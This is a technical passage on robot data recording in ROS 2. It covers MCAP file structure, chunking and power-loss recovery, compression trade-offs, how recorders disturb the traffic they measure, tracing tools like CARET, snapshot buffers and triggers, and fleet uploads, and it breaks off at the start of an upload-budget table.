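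Engineers can sometimes correct a bad calibration after recording if they have the raw sensor data. For *BETTY Dataset* (2025), a company estimated the sensors' positions and timing errors from the recordings, without the checkerboards normally held up in front of the cameras. A recorder can also store the calibration files in an MCAP recording, using the attachment record that the format's specification suggests for such data.

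### Inside an MCAP file

An MCAP file is a sequence of records. Each record starts with one byte for its type and eight bytes for its length, so a program can skip records it doesn't recognise. These are the main types:

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Header | The conventions the file follows and the name of the program that wrote it |
| Schema | The definition of a message type's fields |
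| Channel | A topic's name, its encoding and the number of its schema |
| Message | Channel number, optional counter, log time, publish time and the encoded data |
| Chunk | A batch of schemas, channels and messages, often compressed, with its earliest and latest log times |
| Message index | The log time and position of every message from one channel in one chunk |
| Chunk index | A chunk's position and time span, and the positions of its message indexes |
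| Footer | The position of the summary |

The chunks come first, each followed by its message indexes. The summary, near the end, contains copies of the schemas and channels, all the chunk indexes, and optional statistics such as the number of messages per channel. The footer is last and has a fixed length, so a reader can find it without knowing anything else about the file.

A message record takes up 31 bytes in addition to its data, and its entry in the message index takes another 16. This overhead is negligible for a camera image and modest for most other messages.

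An MCAP file includes the schemas needed to decode its messages, unlike ROS 2's earlier recordings in SQLite, a general-purpose database format. According to the ROS forum post *ROS 2 bag data in PlotJuggler*, the missing schemas made some messages unreadable in tools such as PlotJuggler, a plotting program. In *Record once, read forever*, Foxglove argues that recordings often outlive the code that produced them, and promises never to make a breaking change to the format. Even if Foxglove broke that promise, the open libraries could still read old files.

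### Fetching ten seconds from a remote file

Take a ten-minute recording of the full log from the data budget, about 62 GB, in cloud storage. An engineer wants the front camera and the motion commands for ten seconds. The reader can request any range of bytes from the server, but each request takes time. Following the specification and the implementation notes, it would proceed like this:

1. It fetches the last 37 bytes, which are the 29-byte footer and an eight-byte end marker. The footer gives the position of the summary.
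2. It fetches the summary. For nine topics and 2 MiB chunks, the chunk indexes come to at most about 5 MB.
3. It looks up the two topic names among the channels and finds their numbers, say 3 and 7, and their schemas.
4. It goes through the chunk indexes and picks the chunks that overlap the ten seconds and contain channel 3 or 7.
5. It fetches either those chunks whole, or their message indexes and then just the messages it needs.
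6. It decodes the messages with the schemas.

The two topics produce about 45 MB in ten seconds, but the size of the download depends on the choice in step 5. MCAP writes messages to chunks roughly in order of arrival, so the camera images share their chunks with point clouds and depth images. Fetching whole chunks could therefore mean downloading up to 1 GB. Fetching single messages keeps the download near 45 MB, but the data is scattered over about 500 places in the file, which can mean hundreds of requests. It also works only for uncompressed chunks, because the positions in a message index refer to the data before compression. Either way, the reader downloads at most 2% of the file.

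One way to avoid this trade-off is to store the topics separately. *GrandTour* (2026) published its robot dataset with one file per sensor stream, so that users download only what they need. Anyone who wants the whole scene then has to combine several files. Finding the right file among thousands is a separate problem, which the index inside a file doesn't solve.

### Chunk size and power cuts

The writer collects messages into a chunk in memory and writes the chunk to disk when it reaches a set size. If the writer crashes or the robot loses power, the messages in the unfinished chunk are lost (Smith, 2024, *Understanding MCAP chunk size and compression*). Larger chunks compress better, but the gains diminish as the size grows.

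Foxglove's example settings are 512 KiB for lightweight logs, to reduce the risk of data loss, and 2 MiB for debug logs. Measured in seconds, though, the smaller chunk loses more. At 830 megabits per second, a 2 MiB chunk holds about 0.02 seconds of the full log. At 5.6 megabits per second, a 512 KiB chunk holds about 0.75 seconds of the lightweight one. A log of only motion commands and inertial data would take 5.6 seconds to fill it. (Real chunks of the full log would be somewhat longer than 0.02 seconds, because a single front point cloud is about 2.7 MB and the writer extends a chunk to fit a large message.)

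Teams should choose the chunk size by how many seconds of recording they can accept losing. Smith suggests a size that makes the writer start a new chunk every few seconds. The Rust version of the library also lets a program start a new chunk at any time, which would be useful right after a collision or an emergency stop.

Data in the ROS 2 recorder's own cache and in the operating system's cache is also at risk. By default, Linux may keep newly written data in memory for around thirty seconds before writing it to disk, unless the program forces the write sooner. Data in the Linux cache survives a crash of the recorder but not a power cut. For a slow log, this delay could matter far more than the chunk size, and a team can find out whether it does only by cutting power to a test robot.

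After a power cut, the MCAP file has no summary or footer, so a reader can't jump to a given moment. But most of the data is still usable. A partly written file can be recovered because the writer only appends to it, according to Foxglove's *Introducing the MCAP File Format*. A recovery program starts at the beginning, uses each record's length to find the next one, and builds a new index from the complete chunks.

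Splitting a run into several files, by size or duration, limits this repair to the last file. It also lets the robot upload or delete earlier files while it is still recording. However, an incident may span two files.

### Compression, checksums and fast writing

MCAP can compress chunks with either Zstandard or LZ4, both of which are lossless. In Smith's experience, Zstandard produces smaller files and LZ4 is faster. LZ4 reduced the example recording in the implementation notes from 119 MB to 67 MB. Camera images that are already compressed hardly shrink further, and by default ROS 2's writer leaves a chunk uncompressed if compression doesn't help.

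ROS 2's *rosbag2_storage_mcap* documents several ready-made settings, including zstd_small, which uses 4 MB chunks and the strongest compression. This setting suits files already safe on a server, but on a robot with the lightweight log it would put nearly six seconds of data at risk.

A checksum is a number computed from the data. If computing it again gives a different number, the data has changed. MCAP can store a checksum for each chunk, so that if one chunk is damaged, the others can still be trusted. Checksums take processor time. *Comparison of Rosbag2 Storage Plugins* (Smith, 2022) found in a benchmark that they slowed writing considerably with the method MCAP used then.

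For robots with little computing power, ROS 2 has a setting called fastwrite, which writes messages straight to the file without chunks, compression or a message index. Software reading such a file can't jump to a given point or read only some of its topics. ROS Index therefore advises against using fastwrite for long-term storage and recommends converting the file afterwards, which adds an index and saves space.

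### Earlier formats and Rerun's

The ROS 1 bag also has chunks and two levels of index, but one omission makes it slow over a network. Its chunk index doesn't include the compressed sizes, so a program that summarises the file has to visit every chunk. Alt (2023), in *MCAP vs ROS 1 Bag Index Performance*, timed this with a 15.7 GB bag of 9,855 chunks:

| Time to summarise the file | ROS 1 bag | MCAP |
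|---|---|---|
| Local disk | 0.547 s | 0.013 s |
| Network drive at about 64 megabits per second | 13 min 46 s | 0.185 s |

Alt wrote this for Foxglove, which developed MCAP, but the explanation is convincing because the bag tool made 40,217 jumps within the file and the MCAP tool made two. The test covered only summarizing a file, not reading its messages. But ROS 1's Python library does the same scan whenever it opens a bag, which slows down scripts that process bags too. According to MCAP's *Evaluation of robotics data recording file formats*, the bag format's other main limit is that it accepts only messages in ROS 1's encoding.

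ROS 2 first stored its recordings in SQLite. The default mode wrote fast but could corrupt the entire file if the power failed. A safer mode lost only the last few batches of messages, but it was slower. In Smith's benchmark, the MCAP format was as fast as SQLite or significantly faster when both used their default settings. He wrote to memory instead of a disk so that the disk's speed wouldn't affect the comparison.

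Orlov (2023), in *Improvements in data recording path*, tested recording to a real disk for Apex.AI, a company that sells a commercial version of ROS 2. Eight simulated cameras produced about 1.5 GB a second, some 14 times the rate of the full log in the data budget. The recorder had two processor cores.

| Messages recorded | SQLite | MCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Before Apex.AI's improvements | 68.8% | 92.15% |
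| After the improvements | About 92% | 100% |

The first row is close to what users of the open-source version could have expected at the time. Both formats ran in their fastest modes, which for MCAP meant no chunks and no index, and each run lasted only 13 seconds. The figures therefore measure the formats at their limits and are a poor guide to how they perform on a robot that records indexed, compressed files all day. ROS 2 made MCAP its default format in January 2023.

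Rerun's format, RRD, arranges data by column instead of by message. A column might hold all the x positions of a gripper. When Rerun imports an MCAP file, it splits every chunk by topic, so a query for motion commands doesn't have to fetch point clouds too. Isaac's *Query and train directly from rosbags with a rosbag2 storage plugin* describes an experimental plugin that lets ROS 2 record directly to RRD. A team could then train a model on its recordings without converting them first.

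That conversion adds significant work. *AIRoA MoMa* (2026) describes a similar approach for existing recordings, in which a converter reads each ROS bag or MCAP file once and turns it into tables and video. Engineers can query the output like a database to find bad data before packaging it for training.

Splitting the data so finely creates many small chunks, which reduce performance. Rerun's logging library writes a batch to file about every 200 milliseconds, or sooner if the batch reaches 1 MiB, according to *Optimize chunk count*. A separate command merges the small chunks later. In Rerun's example, it reduced 576 chunks to fewer than 300 in about 2.5 seconds. No published measurements seem to compare RRD with MCAP for writing speed or recovery after a power cut.

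### Lossy compression of video

Lossless compression does little to shrink camera and laser scanner data. Lossy methods shrink it much more by discarding detail. Video formats such as H.265 store an occasional complete picture, called a key frame, and record most other pictures as differences from their neighbours. In *Rethinking Video Storage for AI Training*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared formats on 3,000 robot recordings. Separate JPEG images took 122 MiB per recording, while H.265 video of about the same quality took 12 MiB.

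Separate images are easier to read because each can be decoded on its own, whereas a program that needs one frame of video has to decode others first. Song, Yu and colleagues calculate that when ten frames are requested, each 30 frames apart, an ordinary decoder would reconstruct about 16 frames for every one requested. Their own arrangement, in which each frame depends on at most two key frames, reduces this to about two. For the ten-second request above, if the camera topic contains video, the program has to start decoding at the last key frame before the window.

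Most of the evidence on how lossy video compression affects later use of recordings comes from training robots, and it is encouraging. *Robo-DM* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compressed 335 demonstrations from 5.8 GB to 77 MB, about 75-fold. A robot arm trained on the compressed data picked up a toy tiger and put it in a bowl in all 15 attempts, though with so few attempts the true failure rate could still be as high as about 18%. On a larger dataset, compression raised a model's prediction error slightly, from 1.86 to 1.91. Song, Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant change in success on simulated tasks at about 100-fold compression.

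At much lower data rates, compression does harm. Lu tested policies that received camera images over a slow link. At 4 kilobits per second, a policy succeeded in 145 of 800 trials with a codec that predicted each picture from earlier ones, and in 386 with a codec that also used the known motion of the arm. Lu's codec needed more bits than a leading conventional codec for the same picture quality, but slightly fewer to keep the policy's actions equally accurate. So a picture-quality score is an unreliable guide to whether a recording is good enough for a robot.

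None of these experiments tested diagnosis, which can depend on finer detail. A detector might miss a box during the run because it scored 0.48, just under the threshold, but score it 0.51 on the compressed images. The engineer would then fail to reproduce the fault, which is another reason to record the detector's original scores. Chen, Fu and colleagues store the raw data during the run and compress it afterwards, so that the processor load from compression doesn't interfere with the recording.

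### Lossy compression of 3D scans

Lossy compression damages laser scans more than camera images. Many methods turn a scan into an image in which each pixel is a distance, then apply an ordinary image or video codec. These codecs discard fine detail that people barely notice, but in a distance image a small change in a pixel moves a point in space. *D-Compress* (Wang, Tu and Chen, 2026) compares several methods at 1.55 bits per point, roughly 62-fold compression of a raw point with three 32-bit coordinates (96 bits).

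| Method | Mapping error | Object detection precision | Scans per second on a small PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 0.6% | 62.2% | – |
| D-Compress | 1.4% | 53.6% | 25.1 |
| G-PCC | 2.0% | 45.5% | 1.8 |
| H.265 | 2.7% | 45.2% | 5.1 |
| Draco | 4.2% | 33.1% | 26.2 |

Even the best method, the researchers' own, more than doubled the mapping error. *Been There, Scanned That* (2025) likewise reports that compression shifts points and makes a car's position estimate less accurate. Milder compression does much less damage. In *RENO* (2025), a detector scored 65.64 on scans with 12-bit precision and 65.97 on raw ones.

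If the 62-fold ratio held for the two point clouds in the data budget, they would shrink from 538 megabits per second to about 9. Adding them would more than double the data rate of the lightweight log, but many robots could still handle it. Scans of this quality would show whether a shelf or a person was in the aisle. They would be poor evidence for the sunlight fault, because a codec may smooth away details as fine as a few false points on an empty floor, and it can also create false points of its own. A team that wants to investigate such faults should keep the raw scans from the seconds around each unexplained stop and compress the rest.

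## Measuring the robot without disturbing it

A ROS 2 recorder gets its data by subscribing to topics, which makes it part of the system it measures. It uses processor time, memory and network capacity, and on a busy link it can make other nodes lose messages. Because of this interference, called the probe effect, an engineer who uses a recorder to investigate lost messages may be looking at losses the recorder caused.

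### Why a recorder adds traffic

ROS 2 usually sends messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard for exchanging data between programs. In a process called discovery, programs announce what they publish and what they want to receive. DDS then matches publishers with subscribers. Only matched subscribers receive data, and the publisher sends each one a separate copy. If a message of size s goes out f times a second to n subscribers, the publisher sends n × s × f of data per second. A recorder adds one subscriber, so it increases this by s × f, however many subscribers there already are.

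Recording the front point cloud from the data budget, for example, adds 435 megabits per second. This is the rate with best-effort delivery, in which the publisher sends each message once. With reliable delivery, subscribers report which messages they have received and the publisher resends any that are missing, so a recorder adds somewhat more than s × f.

Logging fewer images doesn't reduce traffic on the link if the recorder discards the rest after receiving them. The recorder then writes only 4.8 megabits per second to disk, but the four cameras still send it 144. To reduce the traffic, a node on the cameras' side has to discard the unneeded images before they cross the link.

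Subscribing can even start traffic. When a topic has no subscribers, DDS sends nothing, even if a sensor driver keeps publishing. As *ros2probe* points out, an engineer who checks such a topic with ROS 2's command-line tools becomes its first subscriber and sees a healthy stream. If the mapping node is listening to the wrong topic name, this check would suggest that everything is fine.

### What the ros2probe experiments found

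*ros2probe* divides the probe effect into four parts: extra discovery traffic, processor and memory use, a record of losses that differs from the real subscriber's, and messages displaced from a full link. The researchers compared the standard ROS 2 tools with their own program, also called ros2probe, which reads network packets without subscribing. They measured all four parts on laptops, and also measured processor and memory use on an Nvidia Jetson and a Raspberry Pi 4B, two small computers common on robots. All the figures are for Fast DDS, one implementation of DDS. With Cyclone DDS, another implementation, they checked only that their program worked.

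The discovery traffic came from a background process that the command-line tools start by default. The paper's own program added no discovery messages. The background process raised the number of discovery messages from 52 to 134 with one other program on the network, and from 1,484 to 2,247 with five.

To compare processor use, the researchers used each tool to measure the rate of a topic carrying 64 KiB messages at 500 a second. On the Raspberry Pi, the standard tool used 26% of total processor capacity, or about one of the four cores, while ros2probe used 3.7%. The standard tool used about 46 MB of memory and ros2probe less than 4 MB. Much of the difference arises because the standard tool, as a subscriber, has to decode every message, while ros2probe can count messages without decoding them.

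The results on lost messages matter most for diagnosis. The researchers made the network drop 10% of packets and compared the standard recorder, rosbag2, with the real subscriber on the same laptop. Their loss rates were similar, at 11.1% for the recorder and 9.2% for the subscriber. But the recorder missed only 9% of the messages that the subscriber missed, close to the 11% expected by chance. At 20% packet loss the overlap was 22%, again about what chance would produce.

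Suppose a robot hits a box because the image of the box never reached the detector. The recording will probably contain that image, since the recorder received its own copy, and an engineer could spend days trying to work out why the detector failed to detect a clearly visible box.

To measure displaced messages, the researchers sent seven workloads from one laptop to another over a wired gigabit link and Wi-Fi, with both delivery settings. They repeated each 60-second run ten times. The table gives the percentage of messages that the real subscriber lost, first with no observer and then while rosbag2 recorded every topic. The last workload is the one from the data budget.

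| Workload (megabits per second) | Wired, best effort | Wired, reliable | Wi-Fi, best effort | Wi-Fi, reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial data (0.72) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2.9 |
| Laser scan (1.4) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Compressed camera (36) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Small point cloud (103) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 19.2 |
| Depth images (147) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1.8 → 41.8 |
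| Large point cloud (435) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 19.3 | 27.8 → 63.8 | 67 → 83.4 |
| Full self-driving workload (830) | 0 → 75.5 | 24.0 → 79.3 | 98.5 → 98.7 | 95.2 → 95.8 |

In 11 of the 14 wired cases, recording doubled the traffic but caused no loss, because the link had enough spare capacity. The full workload did not leave enough, because a gigabit link carries only about 940 megabits per second (Mbps) in practice. Even measuring the rate of a single topic, the front point cloud, raised the load to about 1,265 Mbps and made the subscriber lose 38.5% of its messages. Recording everything raised the load to about 1,660 Mbps.

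These losses are larger than the capacity shortfall, which was about 26% in the first case and 43% in the second. This is probably because a large point cloud is split into about 1,800 packets, and with best-effort delivery, losing any one of them makes the whole message unusable.

Reliable delivery didn't protect the subscriber on a full link. Its acknowledgements and resent messages add to the load, so the wired link lost 24% of the full workload even when no one was observing it. Over Wi-Fi, the same setting caused problems at much lower loads. A team that watches a robot's depth camera over Wi-Fi could cause the dropouts it is looking for, and the tool's output wouldn't show that the tool was the cause.

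### Reading packets without subscribing

Linux can give a program copies of the packets that pass through a network interface. ros2probe uses this feature, so the publisher does not detect it and sends nothing extra. A small filter in the Linux kernel first checks whether a packet belongs to DDS. It lets all discovery packets through, and ros2probe uses these to match publishers to topics. The filter then passes on data packets only for the topics the user has requested. ros2probe reassembles them into messages, finds losses from gaps in the sequence numbers, and can save the messages as an MCAP file.

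Because ros2probe reads the same packets that reach the subscriber, its record of losses matched the subscriber's exactly at both loss rates. In the displacement tests, the subscriber's losses stayed close to those with no observer. (With the full workload on the wired, reliable link they were 25.5% and 19.5%, against 24.0% without it, which *ros2probe* puts down to variation between runs.)

However, this method has a major limitation. ros2probe can't record messages that programs on the same computer exchange through shared memory, because these never reach a network interface. It can still list those topics. It also doesn't support Zenoh, an alternative to DDS that ROS 2 can use, and it can't record a topic without subscribers, since there are no packets to read. It therefore misses some of the most useful diagnostic data, such as a list of rejected detections that no other node needs.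 An ordinary recorder would capture that list by subscribing to the topic.

### Tracing the time inside and between nodes

Tracing shows what a node did between receiving one message and publishing the next, which neither kind of recorder can show, and it adds no subscriber. The standard tool is ros2_tracing, which Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais (2022) describe in *ros2_tracing*. It uses tracepoints, short function calls at fixed places in ROS 2's code that write a time-stamped event when tracing is on.

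Some events occur at startup and record the names of nodes, topics and timers. Others occur throughout the run, when a node publishes a message or takes one from DDS, or when a callback starts or ends. A callback is a function that runs when a message arrives or a timer fires. The events during the run contain only short identifiers, which the analysis software later matches to the names. This keeps the events small, but it means a trace records when a detection arrived, not what it contained.

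Here is an invented trace from the warehouse robot, whose planner runs on a timer every 100 milliseconds:

| Time | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Camera driver publishes an image | – |
| 5 ms | Detector's callback starts | 5 ms of transport and waiting |
| 65 ms | Detector publishes "person" | 60 ms of computing |
| 67 ms | Planner's callback stores the detection | 2 ms of transport |
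| 151 ms | Planner's timer callback starts | 84 ms of waiting |
| 161 ms | Planner publishes a stop command | 10 ms of computing |

More than half of the delay is waiting, and no node is slow. The trace also shows that speeding up the detector by 10 milliseconds would not make the robot stop sooner, because the detection would wait longer for the planner. Speeding it up by 20 milliseconds would get the detection to the planner before the previous timer run, at 51 milliseconds, and the robot would stop 100 milliseconds sooner.

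Timers cause this kind of waiting in real systems too. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes measurements of Autoware on a path of 12 nodes, which suggest that running the timers more often shortens the wait if the computer can keep up. The executor, the part of ROS 2 that chooses which callback runs next, can also cause waiting. The default executor runs one callback at a time and lets it finish, so a stop request can have to wait for a slow image callback in the same program.

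Sometimes the cause of a delay lies outside ROS 2. In an example from Bédard and colleagues, a timer that should have fired every 100 milliseconds once fired after 107.8. They combined the ROS 2 trace with one from the Linux kernel and found that the program had waited 9.9 milliseconds for a processor while other programs were using it.

Lajoie, Bédard and Beltrame (2022), in *Analyze, Debug, Optimize*, followed a real camera image through a mapping system. The image took 297.4 milliseconds to become part of the map, during which a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels about 45 cm. Building the map took 191.0 milliseconds of that, estimating the camera's motion 81.4, and the network and message handling only 24.7. When they moved map-building to another computer over Wi-Fi, the overloaded network delayed images by up to 500 milliseconds, and most images never led to significant processing. A faster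 mapping program would help the first setup but do little for the second.

### How CARET links the events

Following a message through DDS requires more events than ros2_tracing records. *CARET* (Kuboichi, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool of the same name that adds them. *Runtime trace points*, part of the tool's documentation from the self-driving software company TIER IV, describes how the events are linked. CARET matches the publishing call to the DDS write by the message's memory address, the write to the receipt by the time stamp that DDS attaches, and the receipt to the callback by the thread that ran both.

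CARET cannot automatically determine which input led to which output inside a node. The warehouse planner stores the detection in one callback and publishes the command from another, so the events don't connect the two. The user has to describe the connection in a configuration file, and if the description is wrong, CARET reports a precise latency for a path that doesn't exist. The tool that Lajoie and colleagues used finds the link automatically if the node publishes from within the callback that received the message. Otherwise, it also needs a few lines from the user.

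To use CARET, teams have to rebuild their software with a modified ROS 2 library. If one node has two timers with the same period, CARET can't tell them apart and skips the node. TIER IV's *Validating trace data* suggests changing one of the periods slightly, which itself introduces a small probe effect.

### What tracing costs

Bédard and colleagues measured the delay that tracing adds to a message. They ran one publisher and one subscriber on a desktop computer, with messages of 1 to 256 KiB sent at 100 to 2,000 a second, and tested each combination of size and rate for an hour. With every tracepoint on, a message took 0.0033 milliseconds longer on average. This is plausible because a message passes ten tracepoints, and each took about 158 nanoseconds in an earlier study, or 0.0016 milliseconds in total. The increase was between 1% and 15% of the message's original delay.

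That is very small compared with the 161 milliseconds in the warehouse example. But the test used only two nodes, far fewer than a robot has, and ran on a computer with a real-time version of Linux and power-saving features turned off. Bédard and colleagues accept that the overhead could add up on very busy or weak computers, and suggest tracing only some programs or turning off about half of the tracepoints. TIER IV's *Chain-Aware ROS Evaluation Tool (CARET)* describes CARET, which records more events, as having "low overhead" but gives no figure.

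Traces of large systems can also be missing events. When the tracer's buffers are full, it discards events to avoid slowing the robot down. TIER IV's *Tracepoint filtering* warns that this happens with software as large as Autoware, and recommends leaving out nodes and topics that aren't under investigation, such as RViz. An engineer who doesn't know that events are missing could mistake a gap in the trace for a lost message.

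### Tracing across computers and platforms

Recent work has extended tracing to robots and vehicles with more than one computer or software platform. Kuo (2026), in *Performance Profiling and Online Monitoring on Autonomous Vehicle Systems with Time-Sensitive Networking*, modified CARET to merge traces from two computers, which works only if their clocks are closely synchronised. Kuo also wrote ddshark, a passive packet reader that captures only the beginning and end of each fragment of a large message to limit the amount of data. It sends its results through a separate network interface so they don't compete with the robot's own traffic.

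Some cars combine ROS 2 with AUTOSAR Adaptive, a car-industry software platform with a different messaging system. In *BA-TRACE*, Ito, Iwakami and colleagues (2026) added tracepoints to the bridge between the two and followed a simulated point cloud to a braking command. Moving point clouds across the bridge took 7.62 milliseconds on average, while the much smaller detection results and stop commands took 0.59. When the detector found no obstacle, the trace correctly ended before the command. Everything ran on one cloud computer, so the figures include no delay from a real network.

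Tracing can also cover the shared-memory messages that packet capture misses. Agnocast, which passes ROS 2 messages through shared memory, has its own tracepoints. These work with CARET, according to TIER IV's *CARET Support*.

These tools mostly analyse a run after it has ended, but TILDE detects missed deadlines while the robot is running, according to *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). It does so by publishing a small tracking message alongside each original one, as Casini and colleagues explain, and these messages also add traffic.

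### Checks a team can run

A team can estimate the risk before recording anything. For each link, it adds up s × f for all the copies that cross the link, including the recorder's. If the total is close to the link's practical capacity, the recorder will probably cause losses. Wi-Fi needs a much wider margin, because its capacity is lower and varies.

The direct test of whether recording disturbs the robot is to repeat the same task several times with the recorder on and off, and compare message rates and delays. The message counts should come from the nodes that use the data or from a trace, because the usual command for measuring a topic's rate is another subscriber and would disturb even the runs without the recorder. If the byte count on the receiving computer's network interface roughly doubles when recording starts, a second copy of the data is crossing the link.

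Gaps in sequence numbers reveal lost messages, but a gap in an ordinary recording shows only which messages the recorder missed. Finding the messages that the planner missed requires the planner to log the sequence numbers it receives, which takes a few bytes per message. For traces, CARET has a command that reports discarded events, and TIER IV recommends trying it on a short recording before starting a long one.

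The choice of recording computer also matters. Running an ordinary recorder on the machine that consumes the data avoids sending a copy to a third computer, but the publisher still sends two copies to the consuming machine. This happened in the ros2probe experiments, where the recorder and the subscriber were on the same laptop. An ordinary recorder avoids the extra network traffic only if it runs on the publishing machine, which then needs enough processor time and disk speed. A passive reader should run on the consuming machine, because on the publishing machine it would also count packets that get lost on the way.

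## Moving recordings off the robot and finding the right moment

If ten robots each saved the full log from the data budget, they would produce about 30 TB in an eight-hour shift, far more than an ordinary internet connection could upload in that time. A team must therefore decide which seconds to save, which of those to upload, and how engineers will find the ones they need among thousands of files.

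### The rolling buffer

A rolling buffer keeps the latest data by overwriting the oldest. When a trigger fires, the recorder saves the buffer's contents, including the seconds before the trigger, so the recording doesn't start late as it does in hybrid logging. The ROS 1 program *Rosbag_snapshot* works this way, and its announcement compares it to a dashcam. Its buffer holds 30 seconds of data by default, according to ROS Index.

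ROS 2's *Rosbag2* describes a similar snapshot mode. The recorder holds messages in memory up to a limit in bytes, seconds or both, and writes them to a file when a person or program calls a service. Its memory use can reach twice the byte limit. Messages that nodes publish only at startup, such as the map and the fixed transforms, have normally left the buffer by then, but an option adds their latest copies to each snapshot.

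A snapshot ends roughly when the trigger fires, so it doesn't show what the robot did next. Apex.AI's slides *Jazzy Jalisco rosbag2 updates and new features* (2024) list saving data from before and after an event as a planned feature. A team can get the same result by calling the snapshot service a few seconds late, if the buffer is long enough, or by starting an ordinary recording at the trigger.

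Thirty seconds of the full log take up 3.1 GB, or as much as 6.2 GB of memory with the doubling. A power cut also erases a buffer in memory, and may itself be the event that needs explaining. The recorder can instead keep the buffer on disk by continuously writing one-minute files while a script deletes the oldest. A 1 TB disk holds about 2.7 hours of the full log, but the constant writing wears out flash storage. Neither kind of buffer reduces the probe effect, because the recorder still subscribes to every topic the whole time.

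### How long the buffer should be

The buffer has to cover the time from the cause to the visible symptom, the time from the symptom to the trigger, and a few seconds of normal operation for comparison.

Suppose the warehouse robot's wheels slip on a wet patch, which puts its position estimate off by half a metre. It drives on for 25 seconds, then stops in an aisle because, according to that estimate, a shelf blocks the way. A rule that detects lack of progress fires 10 seconds later. To include 5 seconds of normal driving before the slip, the buffer must hold 25 + 10 + 5 = 40 seconds, or 4.2 GB of the full log. A 30-second buffer would start 5 seconds after the slip, so the engineer would see the wrong position estimate but not the slip that caused the error.

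If the team relies on a worker who presses a button two minutes after the robot stops, the buffer must hold 150 seconds of data, which takes nearly 16 GB. That is too much memory for many robots. But ten minutes of the enlarged lightweight log takes only about 525 MB, so a robot can keep a long buffer of small topics alongside a short buffer of raw sensor data.

Teams should estimate these delays from continuous recordings of past faults. Estimates from old snapshots are too short because they leave out delays longer than the snapshot. Some delays are also too long for any buffer. A camera knocked out of place on Monday may cause a collision on Thursday, and only a continuous log would record both events.

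### Choosing triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's button | Odd behaviour that no rule describes | Anything nobody sees, or reports too late |
| Emergency stop | Danger that a person or safety system noticed | Near misses |
| Threshold | Known problems with a number attached, such as a hot motor | Faults in which every value stays in range |
| Disagreement between components | A laser scan that shows an object where the camera's detector found none | Errors that both components share |
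| Model uncertainty | Unfamiliar scenes that lower the detector's confidence | Confident mistakes |

The forum post *YERP + rosbag2 snapshot* proposes a typical threshold trigger, which saves a ROS 2 snapshot when perception delay suddenly rises. A learned failure score can trigger a snapshot in the same way.

False alarms limit how sensitive a threshold can be. A rule that runs ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If one check in 100,000 is a false alarm, each robot saves about three useless snapshots per shift. At one in 10,000, it saves about 29, which would use up the link's capacity and make the real faults hard to find.

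### Failures that no trigger recognises

Suppose the detector regularly misses people in dark clothing, and the robot passes them 30 cm away without touching anyone. Nobody presses a button, every value is in range, and the detector reports no uncertainty because it detected nothing. If robots upload only the recordings that triggers save, the archive will contain no example of this fault. Engineers who judge the detector by the archive will think it works, and if they also train the next detector on that data, it may well have the same fault.

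Triggers also distort event counts. If the number of saved near misses doubles, the robots may have gotten worse or somebody may have lowered a threshold, so each snapshot should include the name and version of the trigger that saved it.

The remedy is to upload some data at random as well. Ten robots on an eight-hour shift produce 28,800 ten-second clips. If the team uploads 48 random clips each shift, and a silent fault is visible in one clip out of 200, the chance that at least one uploaded clip shows the fault is 1 − 0.995⁴⁸, or 21%. After ten shifts it is 91%. Somebody still has to recognise the fault, but 48 clips take only eight minutes to watch.

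Random samples are weak evidence about rare faults. If 480 randomly sampled clips show no fault, the true share could still be as high as about 0.6% (the 95% upper limit), or 180 clips a day across the fleet. For common faults, random samples can give an unbiased estimate of how often the fault occurs, which triggers can't do.

This only works if the draw doesn't depend on the robot's condition. Robots with full disks or bad Wi-Fi lose more of their samples, and they may also be the faulty ones, so the team should count the missing clips. Deliberate pauses also leave gaps. Avala, a data platform whose fleet tools are still in preview, pauses a robot's recording rules while the robot's status is "maintenance". That keeps workshop tests out of the archive, but a fault in the first test drive after a repair could go unrecorded.

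### From the robot to storage

Since most recordings are never worth uploading, it makes sense to send a short description of each file first and the data only when someone wants it. Foxglove's *Foxlet* describes a program of the same name that runs on the robot, watches a folder, and reports each recording's metadata so that the recording is listed in the app. Foxlet uploads a file on request, and can also do so automatically if the filename matches a pattern. A team could put snapshots and lightweight logs in a folder for automatic upload, and leave the full logs on the robot until an engineer asks for one. If the connection fails, Foxlet resumes the upload by itself.

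According to Foxglove's *Manage data* guide, Foxlet ignores any MCAP file without an end marker because it treats the file as still being written. But a file also lacks the marker if the robot lost power during the recording, so the recording of a crash may never appear on Foxlet's list. A repair program that runs at startup would solve this.

Foxlet can delete files after upload or once they reach a certain age. With both settings on, it deletes a file as soon as either condition is met, so the age limit also removes files that nobody has uploaded. These files disappear from the list too, so if a complaint arrives a day after the limit, the engineer will find neither the recording nor any sign in the app that it existed.

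At a site with a slow connection, robots can first copy their files to local storage, which Foxglove calls an Edge Site. This frees the robots' disks quickly, though even over a wired gigabit link, a robot needs about seven hours to copy one shift's full log. Foxglove lists recordings stored there as "At edge" and greys them out on the timeline until somebody queues them for the Primary Site, the main store, which indexes recordings by device, time and topic. The Edge Site then uploads the queued recordings as bandwidth allows. According to Foxglove's installation guide, an Edge Site can also have an age limit for files, after which nobody can import them.

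A robot fleet should keep different kinds of recordings for different lengths of time. Under IntelFactor's *Evidence & retention policy*, an industrial inspection system keeps a small record of every event indefinitely and overwrites any raw video after about 7 days. Pictures of defects typically stay on the local device for 90 days, and the site's long-term storage keeps them after that. A fleet could treat its stops like these events, its snapshots like the defect pictures and its full logs like the raw video, subject to any legal minimum retention period. An engineer could then confirm that a robot stopped last spring even if the video is gone.

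### An upload budget for ten robots

Robots may record over 1 GB per second while a site has only 10 to 100 megabits per second (Mbps) of upload capacity, according to Foxglove's advice on recording and uploading. Take ten robots at a site with 50 Mbps, of which the team reserves 10 for remote assistance and other traffic. One eight-hour shift then needs these upload times:

| Data from ten robots | Size | Time at 40 Mbps |
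|---|---|---|
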